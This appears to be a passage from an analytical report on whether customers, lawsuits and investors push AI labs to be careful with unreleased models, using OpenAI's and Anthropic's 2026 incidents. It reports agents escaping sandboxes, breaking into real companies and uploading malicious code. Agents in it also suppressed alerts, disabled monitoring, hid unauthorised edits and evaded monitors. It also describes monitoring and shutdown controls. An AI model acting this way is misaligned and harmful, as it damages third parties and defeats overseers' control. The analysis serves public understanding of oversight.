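The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) provided evidence of a commercial reason on 29 September. Months before the break-in, two employees had emailed top executives that they were worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities. According to the longer extract in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

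This is the most direct evidence so far that release dates made a laboratory less careful with its internal models. The executives cited the schedule before anyone knew how the tests would end, so they didn't invent that reason later to explain an accident. The employees were also asking for better monitoring during tests, which the ExploitGym agents lacked in July. The newspaper's reporters saw messages from the exchange, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from two anonymous sources.

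The link between that exchange and the break-in is less certain. The prototype had no release date to meet, but a decision about other models may still have affected it, since GPT-5.6 Sol was going through the same test on the same systems. If OpenAI left its tests unmonitored to keep a product on schedule, a research model in those tests would have gone unmonitored too. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

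OpenAI's security problems also seem to predate its consumer business. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter who said staff had raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. A company can have poor security because it grew out of an informal research group, or because its managers have little interest in security. Deadlines may have made an existing weakness worse.

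Business customers and investors, as well as subscribers, are waiting for the new model, and a late release gives Anthropic or Google an advantage. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) relayed remarks from the Times article by Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of the security company Abundant Security, who described OpenAI as a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its systems. The emails therefore support the hypothesis that the need to sell makes a lab hurry, but they do not show that consumers in particular were the cause.

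OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He said it had slowed some research and needed to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* ("OpenAI reportedly received staff warnings before its AI got out of control, but executives ignored them") (杨, 2026). Employees told the Times that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions. In December Brockman also told staff to put near-term revenue first. He therefore had a large say over both the precautions and the sales they might delay.

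Employees can see internal tests that customers cannot, so their warnings could partly make up for what customers don't know, provided they feel safe to speak. In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who say it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. The dismissals will discourage others from raising concerns if the three are right, and may discourage some colleagues even if they are wrong.

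### Looking for a reaction from customers

OpenAI's customers also had reason to worry, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model they were already paying for, had taken part in the attack while its safeguards were reduced. OpenAI addressed this worry by stating that the incident had not affected customer data or the operation of its products, and by publishing how much safer the model was under ChatGPT's normal controls.

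The public pressure in the first weeks was for information. AI executives were demanding more detail within days of the announcement, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. Five days later, Fortune described pressure from security researchers, executives and nearly everyone else in the AI industry, who wanted to learn how the attack had worked so that they could prepare for the next one. A company can satisfy such a demand by publishing a report, without changing how it tests models.

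No known cancellation figures, customer surveys or app data link a loss of users to the break-in, and no large customer is known to have left or demanded new contract terms because of it. ChatGPT users had protested before about something that did not affect their own use, when they boycotted it in March over a Pentagon contract. The lack of visible departures is consistent with the event studies of third-party harm, but nobody can run such a study on OpenAI because its shares are not publicly traded.

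OpenAI's reported revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when the break-in became public. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 that quarter, and new customers who came for it could easily have outnumbered old ones who left over the break-in. Total revenue shows only the net result, so the growth does not prove that customers did not care.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue growth makes a very large, immediate loss from the break-in unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If the break-in cost OpenAI 10% of its revenue that quarter, growth would otherwise have been about 67%, which is possible but less plausible. If it cost 1%, growth would otherwise have been about 51.5%, and nobody can forecast a fast-growing company's revenue closely enough to notice that difference. Even a 1% loss could matter, because it could justify extra monitoring in the invented example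 of an internal safeguard.

Any effect on revenue may also be delayed. OpenAI did not name itself until three weeks into the quarter, and a business with a yearly contract may wait until renewal to leave. Growth did stall in the autumn, with revenue running at around $50 billion a year. The reasons Forlini relayed included a cool reception for GPT-6.2, so dissatisfaction with the product is a better-supported explanation than delayed anger about July. OpenAI's precautions might also have contributed to the stall, if pauses in training left it with a weaker model to sell, but no published figures separate these effects.

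Customers who wanted a supplier with a clean record also had few alternatives. 凤凰网 noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had all disclosed cases of their models escaping from test environments and attacking other computer systems.

### What OpenAI changed, and who was pressing

OpenAI acted within days of discovering the break-in. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most internet traffic from its research systems, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the prototype. It acknowledged that the new controls were slowing its research. Outsiders had barely begun to ask questions at that point. OpenAI had a more immediate reason to act, because agents had just taken over part of its own network and reached credentials for its cloud services, and even a company with no customers would have responded to that.

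The first announced pause in training came on 18 August, when OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its concern to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its frontier safety policy. It did not list customers among its reasons. By then, security researchers and AI executives had been pressing for a full account for nearly a month, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the internal review.

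On 26 August, the day it published its technical report, OpenAI set out new monitoring requirements. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or in a test. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. These rules would have covered the ExploitGym runs.

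OpenAI adopted these rules before the Times published the staff warnings and before California sued. They are the best evidence in this case that a laboratory will take on the burden of internal precautions without a court order. But they don't show why OpenAI acted. It could have feared losing customers, being regulated, or suffering another attack on its own network.

Meanwhile, OpenAI searched its records for other incidents. In late July it reported a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on outside services, and it promised to notify the owners. It eventually notified dozens of third parties. According to 杨, more than ten incidents were public by the time of the Times article, including attempts to break into the websites of American government agencies. This process began with Hugging Face's disclosure, which led to the connection that OpenAI made on 20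 July. Pennsylvania's attorney general also joined a coalition pressing OpenAI for answers. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, described the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released". OpenAI had not released it, and the mistake suggests that officials readily think of AI safety as a matter of products on sale.

A second escape led to a broader pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. California had announced an investigation in September, which may have added to the pressure. The Times article on 29 September and the state's subpoena on 30 September came too late to have caused the pause.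 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

Giving up a release costs sales at a company that depends on new models for revenue, so the hurry hypothesis cannot explain everything OpenAI did. The loss was limited, though, because GPT-6.2 went on sale in mid-November.

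OpenAI described its rebuilt training environment on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had moved the work offline and had its strongest models look for ways out. The models found some, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI then resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

The most complete rules followed on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal deployment and release to customers in turn. Models are trained without a live internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. A central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development"). A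 model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before it goes to customers.

California had sued two days earlier, and the lawsuit might have influenced the timing of the announcement or the wording of the rules. It cannot have prompted the offline training, which OpenAI had described in October. The review before staff use resembles what METR recommended almost two years earlier.

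That review would probably not have prevented the break-in, because the agents escaped during training and testing, before the review takes place. The offline environment and compulsory monitoring deal with that earlier stage. The review matters more for a model that has passed its tests and is about to get access to the company's code and computers.

In a proposal for shared safety rules, OpenAI said that pausing its most capable models had hurt it competitively, and argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company that expected customers to reward its caution would have less reason to worry about this. OpenAI seems to expect customers to move to whoever has the better model, although it also has an interest in persuading other labs to slow down.

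### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the OpenAI Foundation. Bonta accuses them of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights a community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

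Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards while misleading its users and the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

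Customers' ability to discipline OpenAI depends partly on what the company discloses. Bonta says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had published only 27. The state obtained this information through a subpoena, which subscribers cannot issue. No court has tested the claim, and some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial. If the claim is accurate, even customers who followed the news closely could have known about no more than a third of the incidents.

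The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Xinhua reported that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the August rate. If the court instead counted each user OpenAI misled as a violation, a million such users would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

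The size of OpenAI's consumer business may therefore matter in court even if few consumers left. A laboratory that sold nothing would have made fewer public promises about safety, so a state would find it harder to accuse the laboratory of deception. The nuisance claim does not depend on sales in the same way, because it concerns danger to the community. Bonta is asking for binding orders under both laws, and a judge who granted them could require OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models it never intends to sell.

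## The ChatGPT boycott over a Pentagon contract, 2026

The ChatGPT boycott began less than five months before the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Many users deleted ChatGPT, and OpenAI announced changes to the contract three days later. The contract covered AI on a classified network. Subscribers could not buy or observe this AI, and in that respect it resembles an unreleased model that a company uses internally.

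### The refusal and the deal

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wanted Anthropic to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that these could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would end its contract and label the company a security risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

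Hours later, on Friday 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier supported Anthropic's position and said the new deal contained the same core protections. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), titled with the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, and staff with security clearance would oversee their use.

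The contract language OpenAI published was narrower than these promises. It allowed use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention information the government can buy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the wording left out location records, web browsing histories and financial data sold by commercial brokers.

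### What the app data measured

Most of the figures that spread in the following days came from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the company's US data for the first weekend and some of the baselines needed to interpret them.

| ChatGPT in the US | Change from the day before | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
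| Uninstalls | +295% on Saturday | Average daily change of +9% over the previous 30 days |
| Downloads | −13% on Saturday, −5% on Sunday | +14% on Friday; average daily change of +2% over the previous 30 days |
| One-star reviews | +775% on Saturday, +100% on Sunday | More than 5,000 reviews on Monday |
| Daily users | −13% on Saturday, −5% on Sunday | Down 2% on the previous week |

Saturday's fall in ChatGPT downloads can mislead because downloads had jumped on Friday, so some of the fall was a return to normal. If Thursday's downloads are set at 100, they rose to 114 on Friday, then fell to about 99 on Saturday and 94 on Sunday. Sunday's downloads were 17% below Friday's but only 6% below Thursday's.

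The number of daily users has a similar problem. It fell by about 17% over the weekend but was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Many people use ChatGPT for work or study, so use probably drops every weekend.

Large percentages can also come from small numbers. Lee reports that Monday's 5,000 one-star reviews were 480% more than Sunday's. This implies that ChatGPT received roughly 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and about 50 on Friday, so Saturday's 775% rise represents fewer than 400 additional reviews. Monday's protest was much larger, but 5,000 people are still very few compared with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

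Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, so nobody can make the same calculation for the 295% rise. The 9% baseline is also hard to interpret, because an average of daily changes can be positive even when the number of uninstalls ends where it started. If uninstalls double one day and halve the next, the average daily change is +25%. Lee's comparison over several days is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, average daily uninstalls were 200% above the average for the previous 30 days, or three times as high. This was clearly a reaction to something, and the timing points to the contract.

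Claude reached first place in the US App Store on Saturday 28 February. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day signed up in the following week (Fortune, 2026). But Claude had been rising before the dispute. It was 124th in late January and 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl ads, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. After the ads, it stayed in the top ten.

A high ranking is also weak evidence that an app has a large existing audience. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%, so ChatGPT added about 18 times as many people as Claude that day.

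### The campaign's numbers

The QuitGPT campaign started before the Pentagon deal. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that activists formed it after learning that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political committee supporting Trump. At that stage its organisers claimed 17,000 pledges. They also objected to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations, using OpenAI's technology. Some people who left ChatGPT in March may have been angry about these issues as well as the contract.

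The number of participants QuitGPT claimed then grew quickly. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) put it at 1.5 million by 2 March, and later that month the campaign claimed 2.5 million. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported that this total included people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. By June the campaign's website claimed four million. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported that the count included signatures and social media shares, among other things.

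These totals don't measure how many paying customers left. *Raving Against the Machine*, a sympathetic article about the movement, credits the campaign with getting more than four million people to cancel their subscriptions. Four million would be 8% of the 50 million consumer subscribers OpenAI reported in late February. If each had paid $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $960 million a year, or 3.2% of the $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the campaign also counted people who had only signed or shared something.

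### What OpenAI changed

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced new contract language barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban includes deliberate tracking with personal information bought from companies, which closes the gap Axios had described. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Neither side had formally signed the changes when Axios reported them the next day.

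Altman told his staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal on Friday. He said the company had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI industry, but that the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy". TechRadar quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new ways AI could make legal surveillance possible. Brown thought the new language addressed this, but did not want public safety to depend on trusting AI companies or intelligence agencies.

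Critics were less satisfied. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's confused statements during the week had raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may not rule out surveillance that occurs as a by-product of another task, and commentators disagreed about how a court would read them. The amendment added nothing on autonomous weapons, and it protects only Americans. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that civilians in conflict zones were among the biggest losers, and that secrecy would make it hard to learn how military AI affects them.

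The protection for Americans may reflect what American customers were worried about, since a ChatGPT user in Ohio could imagine the government buying her own location data. If so, boycotters were partly protecting themselves, and the boycott is weaker evidence that customers will defend strangers. But OpenAI might have drawn the line in the same place without pressure from customers, because Anthropic's original objection also concerned domestic surveillance, and American law gives foreigners abroad much less protection.

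People other than customers were also pressing for changes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal while users were cancelling. Journalists and lawyers were examining the wording, and Altman had spent part of the weekend answering questions on X. By Monday OpenAI could have seen deletions and cancellations, but not their eventual effect on revenue, so if customers influenced the decision, it was mainly because OpenAI feared future losses.

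OpenAI also gave up little by making the change. It kept the contract and did not have to delay a model. Its earlier Pentagon contract, signed in June 2025, was worth up to $200 million over one year, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). About 830,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in about the same amount in a year. Because OpenAI could answer its critics by rewriting the clause, the boycott did not show whether it would have given up the contract to keep its subscribers.

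### How long the losses lasted

The deletions continued after the amendment. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, found that American uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9–15 March, at about 200% above the app's average. Claude had led in new downloads from 1 to 5 March. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal* called the backlash "short-lived" when ChatGPT regained first place later in the month. But the ranking mostly reflects new downloads, so an app can regain its position while existing users are still leaving.

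ChatGPT uninstalls were up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April, according to Sensor Tower figures in Futurism. Part of the increase came from growth in ChatGPT's user base. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* ("OpenAI reaches one billion active users three years and eight months after launch") (문, 2026) reports that it reached 500 million weekly users in August 2025; it had more than 900 million by late February 2026. Even if the share of users deleting the app each month had stayed the same, uninstalls would have risen by at least 80%. Growth can therefore explain much of April's increase but not most of March's.

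ChatGPT's paying consumers rose from 47 million at the end of 2025 to 55 million in the first quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter*, which cites The Information. Revenue for the quarter was $5.7 billion, and OpenAI remained on course for its annual target. As with OpenAI's revenue after the July break-in, a loss might not show in these totals. Zitron, in *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*, suspected that much of the recent growth came from Go, a cheap plan at $5 or $8 a month. The quarter also ended on 31 March, so it covered only the first month of the boycott.

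By May, however, ChatGPT's apps had a billion monthly users. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% for the first time in March, but the decline began before the boycott, which may have sped it up. Apptopia, a research firm that counts daily American app users, had found a drop from 69.1% to 45.3% between January 2025 and January 2026, mainly to the benefit of Google's Gemini.

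Claude seems to have gained more than ChatGPT lost. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported, based on card payments by about 28 million American consumers, that Claude's paying users increased by roughly 75% between January and mid-May. The growth continued after the jump in March. Many of Claude's new paying users probably kept using ChatGPT too. Sensor Tower found that American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in the first quarter spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT the following month, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*.

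### Why this pressure worked, and whether it would work on an internal model

The public learned of the contract from OpenAI's own announcement. Companies rarely announce that they have connected an unfinished model to their own code or shortened a test. Outsiders usually learn of accidents late and from someone other than the company, as they did with the July break-in. No comparable loss of ChatGPT users is known to have followed that break-in.

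The moral issue was also easy to grasp. People already had opinions about mass surveillance and weapons that choose their own targets, and they did not need to understand how a language model works. A weak sandbox is harder to campaign against. An attack by an escaped model is easier to understand, but customers still have to decide whether the company was reckless or unlucky.

In March, campaigners could target a specific decision that Altman had made on a particular day and could reverse or amend. Carelessness with an internal model tends to consist of many small decisions and omissions by different people, such as staff dismissing an alarm or nobody installing a monitor. Campaigners would struggle to name the decision they wanted reversed, unless a leak or a lawsuit identified one.

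Users also had an alternative. QuitGPT argued that ChatGPT's lead was "fragile" because the company was losing money and market share, Common Dreams reported. Claude was free to download, and Anthropic had just introduced a feature for importing a user's memories from other chatbots. More importantly, Anthropic had visibly refused the terms and suffered for it, so switching expressed a clear preference. Switching is just as easy when the complaint is about an unreleased model, but a user who wants a company that handles such models safely cannot tell as clearly which one to choose, especially when several laboratories have disclosed escapes of their own.

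Some decisions about unreleased models would meet all of these conditions. If a lab announced that it was giving the military an unreleased model without safeguards, and a rival publicly refused to, customers might react much as they did in March. OpenAI seems to have anticipated that customers would object to this, since it promised in its statement on the contract that the Pentagon would not get models with their "guardrails off".

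Even then, customers would be reacting to the announcement, not to what happened afterwards. Subscribers in March could compare the old and new wording of the contract, but they cannot see whether the Pentagon follows it on a classified network. They have to rely on OpenAI's filters and security-cleared staff to detect violations, and on OpenAI to act against a government customer if it finds any. Customers would be equally unable to check a published promise about internal deployment, because the company would control both the model and the records of its use.

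## Anthropic's prospectus, incidents and delayed training run

Anthropic gained many new users during the ChatGPT boycott, but it sells mainly to businesses, and since November 2026 it has also had public shareholders. Business customers probably have a stronger motive than consumers to protect themselves from a careless supplier, so Anthropic is a likely place to find customers influencing how a lab handles its unreleased models.

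### Warnings to investors

Anthropic had to disclose its risks to investors before selling shares. The risk factors in its prospectus run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

Several of the warnings concern models used inside the company. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended, could undermine this research, put vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems or the training of later models, or lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". Anthropic added that it may get worse at measuring how well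 aligned its models are, because they have become better at concealing what they are doing.

The company also acknowledged pressure to hurry, because its success depends on having the best models. According to Mills, it admitted that the models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop and test matching safety measures.

Anthropic also warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and Anthropic only what it has, so victims or governments would bear any damage beyond the company's assets and insurance. Insurers often check a client's precautions before covering it, but they have no reason to check precautions against a risk they won't cover.

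### What a risk factor obliges a company to do

Risk factors have legal force because investors can sue over them. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can claim compensation if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact or was misleading because it left one out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The website The State of AI contrasted this liability with Anthropic's earlier public warnings about AI, which carried no such risk and helped its brand. But the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on its accuracy.

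This law is meant to stop companies from misleading investors. A company that tells investors its models might escape has done its duty to them, whether or not it builds a stronger sandbox. A blunt warning also protects the company, because shareholders will find it hard to complain later about a danger they had read about. If an escaped model damages strangers' computers, they cannot sue under Section 11, because they bought no shares.

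Some American courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to tell investors about four cases in which its models had broken into real systems, rather than only warn that this could happen.

### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after its staff had been using the model for six weeks. With earlier models, staff could start as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. Because Mythos Preview looked so much more capable, Anthropic first limited it to a small group for 24 hours while specialists checked whether it might damage the company's own systems, according to its *System Card* (2026).

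The specialists ran about a dozen sets of tests at once. They replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and they tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive encryption keys. The model refused both. It was better than its predecessor at completing a secret task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. The team found no sign of a consistent hidden goal and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and the model became available for internal use on 24 February.

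Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In several, the model searched the memory of running programs and found credentials that staff had withheld from it. The model also published one employee's internal code on a public web page. When a researcher asked it to stop one test, it also stopped everyone else's similar tests, despite warnings to be careful. In another case, it edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic concluded that the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks, not pursuing a goal of its own.

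The 24-hour review had missed the worst of this behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. It explained that the behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long sessions, which the tests did not reproduce well. For example, the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Even at 0.01%, a tester would have to examine about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Heavy internal use easily produces that many responses, so Anthropic's staff were in effect still testing the model as they worked with it.

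Anthropic responded to what it found by adding training exercises that penalised the model for exceeding its permissions or deleting things destructively, and it said the final version behaved much better. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and judged that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

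Customers probably did not prompt the 24-hour review, because they did not know that the model existed. The review may still have reflected a general concern for the company's reputation, or simply for its own computers. A one-day hold barely affects a release date, so even a company in a hurry can take that precaution.

Anthropic was more cautious about selling Mythos Preview. It decided against a general release, largely because outsiders could use the model's hacking skills for attacks, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work. It said its safety policy did not require this restriction. It also urged those partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. Inside the company, staff used the model widely and often supervised it less closely than earlier models. Part of this difference makes sense because Anthropic can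 trust its own staff not to misuse the model for hacking, but the model's recklessness is just as dangerous inside the company as outside it.

Unauthorised people got into Claude Mythos even though it was not on general sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The article reports that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models too.

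Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first released models with these filters in May 2025. In a separate lapse, the filters did not run from then until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors, who are neither customers nor employees, judge the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models, and that many of the firms vetting them could not have screened out a dangerous person. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs. This looks like a mistake and not a decision to save money, but it lasted eleven months in a channel that customers could not see, while the channel they used was protected.

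### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had found that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of the 141,006 test runs.

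In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environment. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the safeguards that protect commercial versions, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time.

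In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public library that programmers download software from. In its reasoning, it had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the code within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then stole and used the company's credentials.

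According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the remaining case involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release. The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign, but cautioned that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

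A fourth break-in came to light in August, while Anthropic was preparing transcripts for an independent review by METR. The break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a group of transcripts, so the company scanned about 481 million more. It found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

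When Anthropic contacted the victims of the first three incidents in July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Without Anthropic's search, the incidents would probably have stayed secret, so no customer could have reacted to them. A company that cared only about keeping customers might not have searched.

Anthropic had other reasons to check for similar incidents, though. After OpenAI's announcement, journalists and officials were likely to ask every large lab whether the same thing had happened there, and a late discovery would have looked worse than an early admission. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, so by late July it had to consider what the law would require it to tell investors. It may therefore have been open out of conviction, self-protection or both.

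In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. It also disclosed a stronger internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. But it was not slowing development in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### The response from customers

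The law firm Lowenstein Sandler published advice for business customers, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, which treats the incidents as relevant to any organisation that uses such agents. This fits the shared-brand argument because it shows what lawyers thought customers should worry about, but it doesn't show what customers did.

Sales figures are not much more informative. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which included the July and September disclosures, but Mowshowitz pointed to disappointing models, problems with data retention and possibly the season. Any effect of the incidents is hard to separate from these other causes. Large customers can also demand new terms in private, and because a few customers supply much of Anthropic's revenue, those demands could matter a great deal without becoming public.

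Anthropic does expect customers to react to its reputation. Nolan reports that the company warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Customers do not all push a company in the same direction. Consumers had rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but a business that sells to the government may have to consider whether it can safely use a supplier that the government has labelled a security risk.

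In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, called models going rogue a real investment risk because this could lead to lawsuits and regulation, raise security costs and damage business customers' trust. But he also told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Investors who follow his advice have reasons to press for both stronger safeguards and faster releases.

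### A dropped promise and a delayed training run

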